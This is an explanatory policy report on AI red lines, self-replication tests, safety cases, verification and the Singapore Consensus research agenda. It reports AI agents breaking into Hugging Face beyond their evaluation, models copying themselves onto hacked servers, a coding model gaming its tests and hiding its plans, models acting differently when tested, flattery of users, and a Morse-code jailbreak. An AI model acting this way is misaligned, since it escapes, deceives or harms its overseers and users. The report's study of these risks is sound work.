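RepliBench, published by Black and colleagues at AISI in 2025, separately tests four things an agent would need to do to replicate: get hold of its own weights (the parameters that make up the model), install itself on new computers, obtain money or computing power, and stay out of human control afterwards. The researchers divided these into 20 families of tasks and tested seven frontier models. In 15 of the families, the best model had a better than even chance of solving a task at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it did so in only nine families. Models did well at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency, but they failed completely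 at passing an identity check and struggled to set up copies that would keep running. AISI concluded that current models could not yet do every part of replication, though they were improving quickly.

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a US non-profit, reported a test of the whole sequence, including breaking into the machine that would host the copy. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working copy in 81% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. The same companies' earlier models, Opus 4 (released in May 2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025), had succeeded in 6% and 0% of runs. Qwen3.6 27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, also reached 33%. In a separate trial, Qwen3.6 27B was given a single prompt and spread from one machine to three others in turn within three hours.

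These rates leave out the runs in which a model refused. That is reasonable for a test of ability, but GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time. If refusals count as failures, its rate falls to about 15% and Opus 4.6's to 72%. The samples are also small, with 36 counted runs for each of these two models. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model, and Air and colleagues did not show that they can copy themselves. The models also did not build a system "of similar or greater abilities", since Opus 4.6 did far better than that Qwen model on the same task.

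### Why the testers reached different conclusions

The groups set different tasks and helped the models to different degrees.

| Test | What the system had to do | What the testers supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, December 2024 | Start a copy on the same machine | Its own files, the machine, the order to replicate | 5 of 10 and 9 of 10 trials |
| Pan and colleagues, March 2025 | Start a copy on a separate virtual machine | Its own files, login details, the order | 11 of 32 systems succeeded at least once |
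| AISI, 2025 | Solve separate tasks, from renting computers to evading control | Simulated services | Best model likely to succeed in 15 of 20 task families |
| Air and colleagues, May 2026 | Break into a server and start a copy there | The address of a poorly protected server | 81% at best, refusals excluded |

The Fudan systems were given what AISI's models had the most trouble getting. Their weights were in the folder where they started, and they did not have to pay for a computer or hide from anyone. This set-up was realistic for an open-weight model that someone runs at home, but a closed model on a company's servers would first have to steal its own weights. OpenAI and DeepMind were asking mainly about closed models, which Pan and colleagues left out because a copy that still relied on the company's servers would not be independent.

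The second cause is the software around the model. The Fudan software prompted each model to explain what was missing and plan three steps ahead. Pan and colleagues suspect that the companies' testers did not elicit their models' full abilities, but could not confirm this because the companies had not published enough about their own software. This is plausible because models much weaker than OpenAI's succeeded at Fudan. But the companies had set different tasks from Fudan's, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet, so the results do not directly contradict each other.

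AISI designed RepliBench to show when a model *cannot* replicate itself. A model that fails a necessary task probably can't complete the whole process, but passing every task would not prove that it could. Pan and colleagues at Fudan instead looked for one complete success, which is enough to prove the ability under the conditions of the test but is weak evidence about other conditions.

Whether AI systems have crossed the red line depends on which of these questions the Beijing signatories had in mind. Pan and colleagues have a strong case that the line as literally worded has been crossed, because their systems needed an order but no further help, and the signatories wanted every system to need both. But if the line was meant to prevent AI from spreading across the internet without anyone being able to stop it, no test has shown that AI can do this. Palisade's targets each had one easily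 exploited flaw and none of the usual defences, and they stored login details where companies rarely keep them. Outside a test, an agent would also have to find vulnerable servers with the right chips, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle.

The models would also have to try to replicate themselves. In a December 2025 report that Air and colleagues cite, AISI said it had seen no spontaneous attempts at replication in its tests, although success rates had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. Other researchers have provoked attempts. In one experiment Air and colleagues describe, more than half of the models tried to copy themselves under operational pressure.

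*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes a harmless case that the literal wording might also cover. The models respond to a prompt by producing a text that is also a computer program. When the test environment runs the program, it trains a new model to produce the same text, and the process repeats for further generations. The early models are trained only on this text. Whether they copy themselves "without assistance" depends on whether prompting them and running their code counts as assistance. The rule does not quite express what the signatories feared, because it might forbid these models and sets no condition on how dangerous the copy is.

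### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation of their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. They seemed to focus mainly on how the evaluation was scoring them. OpenAI afterwards paused some of its model training, Ghaffary reported for Bloomberg in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

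The attack was autonomous in the sense relevant to the red line, because OpenAI had asked the agents to hack only within a test that did not include Hugging Face.

The losses are harder to judge, and the number of agents involved does not measure them. If Hugging Face had to pay for a few weeks of investigation and repairs, the loss was real but probably far below what the Beijing signatories meant by catastrophe. If customers lost valuable data, that judgement would change. The wording is also unclear about whose losses count. A pause in training leaves expensive computers idle, so OpenAI's own costs might have been larger than Hugging Face's.

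The line also limits what a system is *able* to do, so low losses would not show that the systems had stayed within it. Agents that can break into a company on which many other developers depend could plausibly do serious harm if they had a different aim. On this reading, the attack is good evidence that the systems had crossed the line, but not proof, because causing a large loss takes more than breaking in.

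The red line on power seeking may fit the case better. The agents gained unauthorized access to another company's systems, apparently to learn about their own test. It is hard to see this increase in power as anything but undue. An evaluator applying this line would not need to estimate the cost of the damage.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

Two months after the attack, Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research and development its own model does. The company wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that outsiders needed more information as the world considered slowing AI down. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. If an AI system is doing a quarter of the work of building its successors, the Beijing line on self-improvement seems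 close.

Anthropic uses "leads" for level AL4 on a scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it would also notice the problem, decide what to do, and test and deploy the solution alone. Anthropic says none of the work it measured has reached AL5. Mint credits the scale to the research group Epoch AI, which has itself rated more than sixty research tasks from 0 to 5 on how far it thinks current AI can automate them.

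On the most natural reading, this is not improvement "without explicit human approval and assistance". People choose the tasks and supervise, and they do more than that for the other 74% of the work. A new model needs all of the work, so Claude could not have produced one alone in this arrangement. The figure is also a share of tasks, so even if it doubled, people might still be essential for the remaining half.

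That answer is open to doubt, because supervision is not quite the same as assistance, and when tens of thousands of agents are at work, people can end up approving little of what they do. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agents carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and passed about 50 cases a week to people. Staff may have approved the tasks, but they cannot have approved more than a tiny fraction of the billion or so decisions that followed. The Beijing signatories did not say whether explicit approval is needed for each task or for each decision.

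The index also measures how Anthropic's staff use Claude, whereas the signatories' red line concerns what a system could do if people stepped back. Claude might be able to do more alone than the company allows, or it might fail soon after supervision stopped, and only an experiment could show which. The ratings themselves need some caution, because Anthropic derived them from internal records such as Slack messages and acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to judge AI work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

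METR, which had better access than the public, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. An early-warning threshold is a level of capability at which a developer should start taking stricter precautions because a more dangerous level may be near.

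Readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that it could help other developers speed up. This problem will probably recur with the red line on self-improvement, because the best evidence that AI is accelerating a company's research is also useful to its competitors. METR added that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

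### Lines that nobody can measure

These cases support the objection that the Beijing list can't restrain developers if nobody can measure whether a line has been crossed. A developer accused of crossing one can always choose an interpretation under which it hasn't. OpenAI could point out that the losses from its agents' attack were not "serious", and Anthropic could point out that its staff still supervise. When Pan and colleagues announced that two widely used models had crossed a red line, there was no agreed test to confirm or reject the claim.

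Companies have also relaxed their rules on autonomous replication as models have got better at it. Air and colleagues point out that Anthropic once treated it as a reason for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a category that no longer affects whether a model can be released. The companies may have had good reasons, for example that replication is not very dangerous without other abilities, but a threshold is a weak restraint if a company can drop it when its models approach it.

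The signatories anticipated part of this. In the same statement, they asked for methods to make the lines testable "prior to there being a meaningful risk" of a system crossing them. They wanted more money for attempts to make models misbehave under test, and automatic tests that could keep pace with development. So it is unfair to read the five red lines as rules the signatories considered finished. Laws often begin with words like "undue" and "serious", which regulators and courts later define more exactly.

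They also put the burden of proof on developers. If a red line is worded too vaguely to tell whether a model has crossed it, that uncertainty becomes a reason to hold the model back, whereas it would favour the developer if a regulator had to prove the breach. Zeng, Guan and colleagues, writing from Beijing, similarly argue that red lines should constrain the people and organisations behind AI as well as the systems. But shifting the burden of proof only works if someone has the power to reject a developer's inadequate proof.

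The reply is weaker on timing. If the Fudan results are right, the first models able to copy themselves came out about three months after the signatories asked for tests to be ready in advance. More than two years later, researchers still use different definitions of replication, and how to judge the two cases from 2026 depends on words that nobody has defined. The signatories returned to the problem in Shanghai in July 2025 and called for red lines that others could verify.

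Some red lines are closer to being usable than others. For replication, testers could agree fairly soon on what help a system may receive and which defences it must overcome, since they already have working tests to compare. Specifying how large a financial loss counts would make the cyberattack line much clearer, even if people argued about the amount. Power seeking is harder because evaluators have to judge what a task justified, and deception is harder because they have to find out what a system has hidden. A government could therefore start by enforcing the lines on replication and cyberattacks.

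## What the dialogues ask of developers and governments: safety cases, audits and verification

The Beijing signatories wanted developers to show through careful tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems would not cross the red lines. They did not say how a regulator should use this evidence. Six months later the scientists in Venice took up enforcement, as FAR AI reported in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) describes a procedure that covers a model from development to use. The Ditchley Park signatories had asked for several parts of this procedure in 2023, and the Shanghai signatories returned to the main ones in 2025.

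### One model's path through the scheme

Suppose a country has adopted everything the dialogues propose, and a company there is about to train a model more capable than any it has released.

The company first registers its plans with the national AI safety authority. In Beijing, the scientists asked for registration of both training runs and finished models above certain levels of computing power or capability. Only computing power is a practical criterion before training, because nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists. The scientists gave no figure. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, suggested in July 2026 that countries could use 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations as a common reference point, according to Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report*.

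The company then tests the model against early-warning thresholds. If the model stays below all of them, limited testing is enough. The Venice signatories set no thresholds, but the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 with red lines and early-warning indicators in seven areas, including cyberattacks, self-replication and deception. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes a companion report that assessed 18 models against them.

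If the model crosses the threshold for cyberattacks, the company must write a high-confidence safety case before deploying it. The signatories define this as "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community" that the design is safe. For sufficiently advanced systems, the safety case should also cover the company itself, including what its staff are rewarded for and who is accountable for mistakes.

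In an invented example, part of the company's argument might start from an estimate that criminals will make 10,000 serious attempts a year to use the model for an attack. The model complies with 1% of them, which leaves 100. A separate monitor misses 5% of those, so five attempts a year get through, and the company has to show that five is tolerable. The multiplication is valid only if the monitor fails independently of the model. If the tricks that get past the model usually get past the monitor too, the real number could be close to 100. A good assessor would therefore spend more time checking whether the failures are independent than checking the arithmetic.

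The Venice signatories want independent auditors to have enough access to staff, systems and records to check a company's claims before release. The scientists at Ditchley Park also wanted audits to cover information security, including whether a thief could copy the model. According to the text CHAI published, they wanted developers to tell the authorities how they expected a system to behave in outside tests and after release. Making these predictions would take little effort, and poor ones would show that a company does not understand its model well enough to vouch for it.

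The government could also require independent experts to approve the safety case for a model above a threshold before the company deploys the model or trains it further. The Venice signatories say only that states "could" do this, but that states "should" mandate tests and audits. The earlier Ditchley Park signatories were firmer and wanted developers of the most advanced models to satisfy regulators during training as well as before release. A model can do harm before release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still undergoing an evaluation, so a safety case due only at deployment would have come after the break-in.

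After release, the company monitors the model's behaviour automatically, incidents go into a central database, and the authorities receive reports on where critical systems have come to depend on AI. The signatories ask for this because they expect AI systems to deal increasingly with each other as well as with people, which may create risks that are hard to predict from tests.

They also want software that checks whether the safety case's assumptions still hold while the model is in use. If the company assumed that the model would never control industrial equipment and a customer connects it to a power station, the software should detect this and shut the model down safely. The shutdown has to be safe because stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause damage.

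The shutdown proposed at Ditchley Park was more drastic. The authorities would immediately terminate any system that crossed a red line, along with every copy of it. The Venice check acts before anything has gone wrong and may affect only one installation. Neither would work reliably for an open-weight model, because whoever runs a copy can delete the check and nobody knows where all the copies are. A convincing safety case for such a model would have to show that it stays safe even after users remove its safeguards.

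### What governments would have to set up

Much of this requires an authority that can reject a developer's evidence. The Venice signatories want each state to give its authority the power to detect and respond to AI incidents, and want these national authorities to prepare a joint contingency plan for severe ones. An international body would bring the authorities together and ensure that every participating state adopts a minimum set of measures: model registration, disclosure and tripwires.

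The signatories do not define "tripwire", which ordinarily means a warning sign that triggers a response agreed beforehand. Two governments might agree, for example, that a developer whose model breaks out of a test environment must suspend the work and inform both of them within a day. This lets officials settle the response before they are under pressure to excuse a particular company. The statement contains no examples, so governments still have to agree on specific tripwires, which is the hardest part of the negotiation.

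Incident reporting also requires a decision about what counts as an incident. According to *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), the UK's AISI reported on 4 August 2026 that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken 19 unauthorised actions during controlled cyber tests. The actions caused no known harm. If developers had to report only harmful incidents, an authority might never hear of such cases, which are the kind of early sign it most needs. The Strategic Foresight Group's proposal would probably cover them, because it calls for reports within about 72 hours on attacks, stolen models and systems that act beyond their intended limits.

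The international body would begin as a meeting place for regulators. Over time it could set standards for verification and use them to check whether states enforce their own rules. In the longer term, the signatories want an international regime that prevents anyone from developing models that could pose global catastrophic risks. Diena.lt's *Daugiau nei 20 šalių lyderiai ragina dirbtiniam intelektui nustatyti pasaulinius saugiklius* reported that leaders of more than 20 countries asked UN members in September 2026 to consider a body with some of these functions, including calling states together when AI passes certain capability limits. The United States and China did not sign the request.

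To make states comply, the Beijing signatories proposed that a country's access to world markets depend on an international audit of its regulations rather than of each of its models. A country with lax rules might attract developers, but they could not sell abroad. According to the IDAIS text, the signatories thought this would effectively prevent the development and deployment of systems that breach red lines.

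Restricting market access would put limited pressure on some developers. American and Chinese developers have large home markets, and a company that uses a model only for its own research does not need to sell it anywhere. Open-weight models cross borders as free downloads. In the Venice statement, loss of market access is only one example of a possible penalty. But importing countries can impose it without the exporter's consent, so a large enough group of them could begin without the United States or China.

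The signatories would let national rules vary but want states to recognise each other's. A company that sells in thirty countries would then not need thirty safety cases, which gives it a reason to prefer this scheme to separate national laws. But unless the international body also audited the authorities, developers could apply to the most lenient one and use its approval everywhere. Another proposal is for states to give AI engineers a personal duty to protect the public, like that of doctors and lawyers. An engineer who thought a safety case was misleading would then have legal grounds to refuse to support it.

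### Checking whether a claim is true

A safety case is of little use if the tests it describes never took place. The Venice signatories therefore call for research on methods for verifying claims, so that a government could check a developer's test results and whether the promised safeguards are in place. Later, one state might use the same methods to check another's claims, such as a claim to have declared its large training runs. The signatories name three approaches (independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips) but do not explain how each would work.

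Auditors can rerun a test, read internal records and interview the engineers. This can establish that the company ran its tests and reported them correctly, but it cannot rule out a second, stronger model hidden by the company. Other people also have to trust the auditor. A Chinese official reading METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic, for example, would have to take the word of an American organisation.

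Software can make a company's records harder to falsify. Before a test, the company can compute a hash, a short code derived from the file that contains the model's parameters. Changing even one parameter produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the model from the hash. If the company deposits the hash with the authority, an inspector can later compare it with the hash of the model in use. A match is strong evidence that the company deployed the model it tested. But the inspector still needs a trustworthy way to compute the second hash, and a match does not show whether the company left events out of its records. Companies also often adjust a model after testing, and even a harmless correction would change the hash, so someone would have to decide whether to repeat the tests.

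AI chips could in principle keep a signed record of the work they do. Inspectors could use these records to estimate how much computing power went into a training run, which a state would want to know about a rival's undeclared runs. The records would not cover chips that lack this feature or show whether the resulting model is dangerous. A government that suspects its rival would also worry about forgery, because the rival has the chips and plenty of time to take them apart.

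The signatories want these methods to be secure and protect private information, and want international teams to develop them and try to break them. Joint work makes sense because neither the United States nor China is likely to trust a device that the other designed alone. But even perfect verification of a company's claims would only confirm that it had reported its tests honestly, and the tests might be poor.

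### The Shanghai statement and AI systems that deceive

Poor tests became a more pressing worry in July 2025, when scientists meeting in Shanghai stated that some existing AI systems show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". IDAIS says they supported this with several examples and case studies. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the statement, points out that earlier dialogues had described the risks as largely in the future.

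"Propensity" is the stronger claim. An experiment that tempts a model to evade its overseers can prove that the model is able to do so, but it is weaker evidence of how often the model would do so in ordinary use. The signatories were more cautious about future systems, writing that evidence increasingly suggests advanced ones "may deceive humans and escape our control".

Their first call is for safety assurance from developers of frontier AI. They say governments should require rigorous evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and monitoring before and after deployment. Most of this was already in the Venice statement, but the risk of deception makes monitoring after release more important. If a model behaves well only during tests, the company will find out only by monitoring it in use.

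The second call is for global red lines that others can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. The Shanghai red lines cover only actions that AI must never take, whereas the Beijing list also limited abilities. The World Economic Forum (2025) had used a similar idea a few months earlier, with "unauthorized self-replication" as one example. To enforce such a rule before a model is released, regulators would need evidence about what it is likely to do.

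The third call is for research into AI that is safe by design, with safety built in from the start instead of added later. A project at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the hosts, gives some idea of how far this research has to go. It applies formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, to code that AI agents write. A successful proof would show that a particular piece of code is correct, but not that the agent will behave well in its next task.

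In *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, Yicai's report on the conference, Jin (2025) describes the Shanghai text as the first global call to keep AI under human control and aligned with human values, although the Ditchley Park signatories had asked for both in 2023.

### A third of the research budget

The scientists' most concrete demand concerns money, and it changed between meetings.

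| Statement | Who should pay | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, 2023 | Leading developers, for AI safety; government agencies, for academic and non-profit research | At least one third of the developers' AI research and development; at least the same proportion from governments |
| Beijing, 2024 | Developers and government funders | At least one third of their AI research and development budgets |
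| Venice, 2024, as IDAIS published it | States, philanthropists, companies and experts, through global funds | "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development |
| Venice, 2024, as Noema printed it | The same | Eventually a third of AI research and development |
| Shanghai, 2025, as summarised by IDAIS and Concordia AI | Not specified | Investment in safe-by-design research, with no share given |

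Neither version of the Venice demand carries a note on which came first, so the number could equally have been removed before publication, weakening the demand, or added later.

The Venice proposal also differs in who controls the money. Under the first two statements, a developer could meet its target by paying its own staff. The Venice funds would support independent researchers, who could publish results that embarrass a developer and design checks it would not choose for itself. But outside researchers usually know less about the newest models, so they would need access as well as grants.

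The demand is large for a company that spends 5 of every 100 research dollars on safety. To raise that share to a third without raising its budget, it would have to move another 28 dollars out of other research. To reach a third while keeping other research at 95 dollars, it would have to raise safety spending to 47.50, more than nine times as much. The first option slows the company's work on more capable models, and the second raises its total research spending by over 40%. Either would be hard to accept if its competitors were not doing the same.

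Whether a company spends close to a third on safety depends heavily on how it classifies its spending. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it both safer and a better product. Security work that prevents theft of the model protects both the public and the company's property. The Ditchley, Beijing and Venice signatories did not define which spending counts as safety research or give a starting figure for measuring progress. A company could therefore announce a large increase by relabelling what it already does. A government would need a common definition and audited accounts before adopting the target.

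### Can anyone write a quantitative safety case today?

The Venice scheme centres on safety cases, so it depends heavily on whether developers can produce them. The version of the statement printed in Noema calls for developers to demonstrate "a low probability of harm", while the version IDAIS published calls for an analysis that would convince scientists. Both require someone to quantify a model's failures.

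Testing alone does not show that a model's failure rate is low enough. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate *p* compatible with this result at 95% confidence solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives roughly *p* = 3/*n*. After 1,000 perfect tests, the true failure rate could still be 0.3%. To show that it is below one in a million, the company would need about three million tests with no failure. Even that might not be enough, since the agents on Anthropic's busiest internal platform took about a billion decisions, and one failure per million would mean a thousand failures. Most would probably be harmless, but the company would have to show why in its safety case.

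The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. The International AI Safety Report 2026 warns that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in practice, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). Attackers make the problem worse because they search for the unusual requests on which a model fails. Some models can also now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) notes. Three million perfect tests of such a model might show only that it behaves well when tested.

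Other engineers use theory where testing is limited. A bridge designer does not need to load a bridge a million times, because she can calculate the stresses from its shape and the strength of its steel. Nobody can similarly calculate what a large language model will do from its parameters. Yao, who has signed all the statements, told Yicai that artificial general intelligence lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. The Venice signatories wrote that "we have not yet developed the necessary science to control and safeguard" very advanced AI.

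Some safety cases are possible now. If a model cannot do even the easy parts of a cyberattack, its developer can make a good argument that it cannot carry out the whole attack. But models need a safety case once they have passed a capability threshold, and by then this argument is mostly unavailable. A developer could also restrict how people use the model, for example by running it without internet access for a few vetted customers, and estimate the remaining risk. For the general release of a frontier model that has passed a threshold, it is doubtful that anyone could write a quantitative safety case that deserved high confidence.

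Critics can therefore object that a government adopting the requirement would in effect ban the most capable models while appearing only to regulate them, and that the public would never debate the drawbacks. Those drawbacks could be serious, because defenders use the same models to find flaws in their own software, and developers elsewhere would carry on under weaker rules.

Some of the scientists would accept that the requirement could stop development. When the Ditchley statement came out, Russell commented that if developers could not demonstrate safety, "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." The argument for this position is that if a developer cannot show that a system is safe, that is itself a reason for concern. Regulators do not let a medicine skip trials because they would be difficult, and the people whom an AI-enabled attack would harm never agreed to take the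 risk. The requirement would also give companies a strong reason to fund better methods of proof, which bring them little commercial gain at present but would become necessary for selling a more capable model.

This is a good argument for a strict requirement, but a government that accepts it should be open about the consequences. Under the Venice text, a government could easily avoid this, because "high confidence" is not given a number and the "scientific community" does not agree on how dangerous AI is. A panel that shares LeCun's doubts about catastrophic risk might approve almost any safety case, while one that shares Russell's views might approve none, so the same law could have little effect in one country and amount to a ban in another.

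A government could reduce this uncertainty by setting the acceptable level of risk itself and leaving experts to judge only whether a developer has met it. It could also permit models above a threshold only in restricted settings where their developers can make a safety case, and allow more settings as the methods improve. Developers could then keep selling their best models for some uses, and the public would know which uses were forbidden and why.

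## The research priorities in the 2025 and 2026 Singapore Consensus

A developer who had to write a quantitative safety case today would lack many of the methods for it. *The Singapore Consensus* lists research that could supply them. The 2025 version sorts this research into three layers: assessing the risks of AI systems, developing systems that people can trust, and controlling them once they are in use. It describes this as defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection are used so that the failure of one does not cause harm.

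### How the three layers fit together

Suppose a risk assessment finds that a new model could substantially help criminals carry out cyberattacks. The developer can respond in the development layer by training the model to refuse such requests, or in the control layer by watching for users who seem to be planning an attack. After either change, the developer has to assess the risk again, so work in one layer creates work in the others.

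The layers also overlap, which the 2025 drafters illustrate with a filter that blocks questions about bioweapons. The filter sits outside the language model. An engineer who thinks of the language model alone as the system would call the filter a form of control, because it restrains the model from outside. An engineer who thinks of the whole product as the system would call it part of development, because the filter is one of the product's components. (In the caption where they explain this, the drafters give the numbers of the wrong layers, probably because they had reordered them.)

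The choice of boundary affects both safety cases and testing. A developer could count the same filter twice in a safety case, once as a feature of the design and once as a control. A test of the whole product shows little about the model inside it. If the developer later releases the model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter.

### Finding out what a system can do

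Testers tend to find only the dangers they think to look for. The 2025 Singapore Consensus describes a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system's release. A tester who had asked in plain English might have concluded that the system refused such requests. The worst behaviour that testers find is therefore only a lower bound on the worst a system can do. The Consensus calls for research on drawing out hidden abilities more reliably, and on efficient ways to infer that a model has an ability it rarely shows.

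A complete list of a model's abilities would not show how much the model helps a person, because the person might have found the same information elsewhere. Uplift studies are controlled trials that measure this help, and some AI companies have used them to test how much models help people plan biological attacks. The 2025 Singapore Consensus suggests that these studies follow the example of drug trials, which begin with small, controlled tests and gradually move to real conditions.

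Such studies need many participants. If 20 out of 100 people complete a task with the model and 10 out of 100 complete it without, the observed success rate is twice as high with the model, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from almost zero to about 20 percentage points. The result would be compatible with either a negligible effect or a very large one.

Even a large study can measure the wrong thing. A test lacks internal validity if a model can score well by exploiting a quirk of the test, and external validity if the score does not carry over to real use. It lacks construct validity if it is meant to measure something abstract, such as a tendency to seek power, but measures something else. The 2025 Singapore Consensus points out that different tests of AI systems' values can give very different results because of simple details of the experimental design. Until researchers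 solve this, a regulator who reads that a model "values" human life may have learned only about the test. Better measurement would also help developers, who could work with smaller safety margins if they knew the risks more exactly.

A further problem for outside evaluation is that developers fear evaluators might leak the model. The Singapore Consensus describes an ideal double-blind arrangement, in which the evaluator cannot access the model's parameters and the developer cannot know which tests the evaluator runs. This protects the model from theft and prevents the developer from training it for the tests. According to the Consensus, researchers already know that secure methods are possible, but have not settled how much access each kind of test requires.

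### Specifying, building and checking a system

In the development layer, the Singapore Consensus follows the steps of ordinary safety engineering: specify what the system should do, validate the specification, design the system, and verify that it meets the specification. Its example of a chatbot that flatters users shows why both validation and verification are necessary. If a developer trains a chatbot to say what users approve of, it may learn to pander to their opinions. Verification would find no fault, because the chatbot does what the specification asks. Validation should catch the problem, because people do not need a chatbot that always agrees with them. In April 2025, the month of the first Singapore conference, OpenAI's tests reportedly missed excessive flattery in its model GPT-4o, which then affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm.

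The drafters' second case is harder to fix. An AI system that wrote computer programs looked for ways to exploit its scoring. It wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning, then submitted programs that passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, the system learned to hide them and kept exploiting the tests. This attempted fix in the development layer weakened the control layer by making the system harder to monitor.

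Writing a specification also requires deciding whose wishes count. The 2025 Singapore Consensus describes disagreement about how AI should behave as "a fundamentally unsolvable problem" and calls for research on accepted ways of managing it, such as voting.

For open-weight models, the main design problem is tampering. The 2025 Singapore Consensus reported that a few dozen steps of training on harmful data, each a small adjustment of the parameters, were often enough to undo the best protections. The 2026 Singapore Consensus reports that the best methods for making a model "unlearn" a subject now withstand several hundred steps. This is an improvement, but training a model for that many steps is still little work for a determined user.

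Filtering the training data seems more promising. When researchers removed texts about biological hazards before training a model, it resisted later attempts to teach it the subject more than ten times as well as models given the usual protections after training, which teach a model to withhold what it has learned. But researchers do not yet know which abilities filtering works for, and a user who has the missing texts could still include them in a question.

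System verification would ideally end in a mathematical proof. The Singapore Consensus notes that formal verification gives a 100% guarantee, but only under stated assumptions, and that nobody can yet use it to give strong assurances about how frontier systems will behave. It also calls for work on interpretability, the study of why a model behaves as it does. Some models have given a logical argument for an answer that was really based on a pattern, such as the correct answer always being "B". An evaluator who read only the argument would be misled about how the model reached its answer. If researchers could follow the computation inside the model, they could find such cases without relying on the model's own explanation.

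The 2026 Singapore Consensus is more sceptical about interpretability. It notes that some companies now use interpretability to supplement their safety tests. The most ambitious form, mechanistic interpretability, tries to explain a model's internal workings, but the 2026 Consensus doubts whether this is more useful in practice than simpler methods.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Both editions contain a scheme for judging how hard a system would be to control, based on its autonomy (acting independently), generality (working in many fields) and intelligence (doing a task well). Systems with all three properties are the hardest to control.

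A robotic lawnmower is autonomous but neither general nor intelligent. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one field but lacks autonomy and generality. The drafters consider both easy to control. A future self-driving car that is better than any human driver would be autonomous and intelligent, but they consider the risk of losing control over it negligible because it could do only one job. The car could still kill people in accidents, so the scheme covers loss of control and not safety in general.

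The 2025 drafters derive three research directions from the scheme, each of which removes one property:

| Property removed | Research direction in 2025 | Closest proposal in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Train systems that have little or no agency of their own | Confine agents to closed environments, so that they cannot do much damage |
| Generality | Limit a system to certain fields and remove risky knowledge | Make models unlearn dangerous subjects |
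| Intelligence | Cap how well a system performs | Use a weaker model where the task does not need a strong one |

The proposals on autonomy changed most. The 2025 Consensus proposed building systems that do not act as agents, whereas the 2026 Consensus mostly accepts that agents exist and proposes ways to contain them. It mentions an agent that deleted a software company's work in July 2025, which a closed environment might have prevented. By then companies were selling agents widely, so a proposal to build systems without agency would have had little effect on the products people were using.

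The 2025 direction also has a technical weakness, because autonomy does not depend on the model alone. The researchers at Fudan University whose systems copied themselves had turned ordinary language models into agents by connecting them to software that ran commands. If a developer released a model trained to have little agency, a customer could add much of the missing autonomy with a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step. Limits on generality have a similar weakness, because a user can split some harmful projects into tasks that each look harmless. Capping intelligence is harder to get around, but it conflicts most directly with what developers sell.

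### Monitoring, interrupting and overseeing a running system

The 2025 Singapore Consensus begins its section on control with familiar methods, such as companies monitoring their users to find those who want to misuse a model. A careful criminal may evade this by spreading the work over several accounts, and strict monitoring can also block researchers who attack the model to report its weaknesses. The research goal is to catch the criminals with few false alarms.

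Interrupting a system safely is sometimes difficult too. If someone switches off an AI system while it is driving a car, another system has to take over. The Singapore Consensus therefore calls for research on handing critical tasks to a specialised backup. A more theoretical problem is corrigibility, which means that a powerful agent allows an authorised person to shut it down or change its goals. Corrigibility is hard to guarantee because an agent may have a reason to resist anyone who would stop it from achieving its goal.

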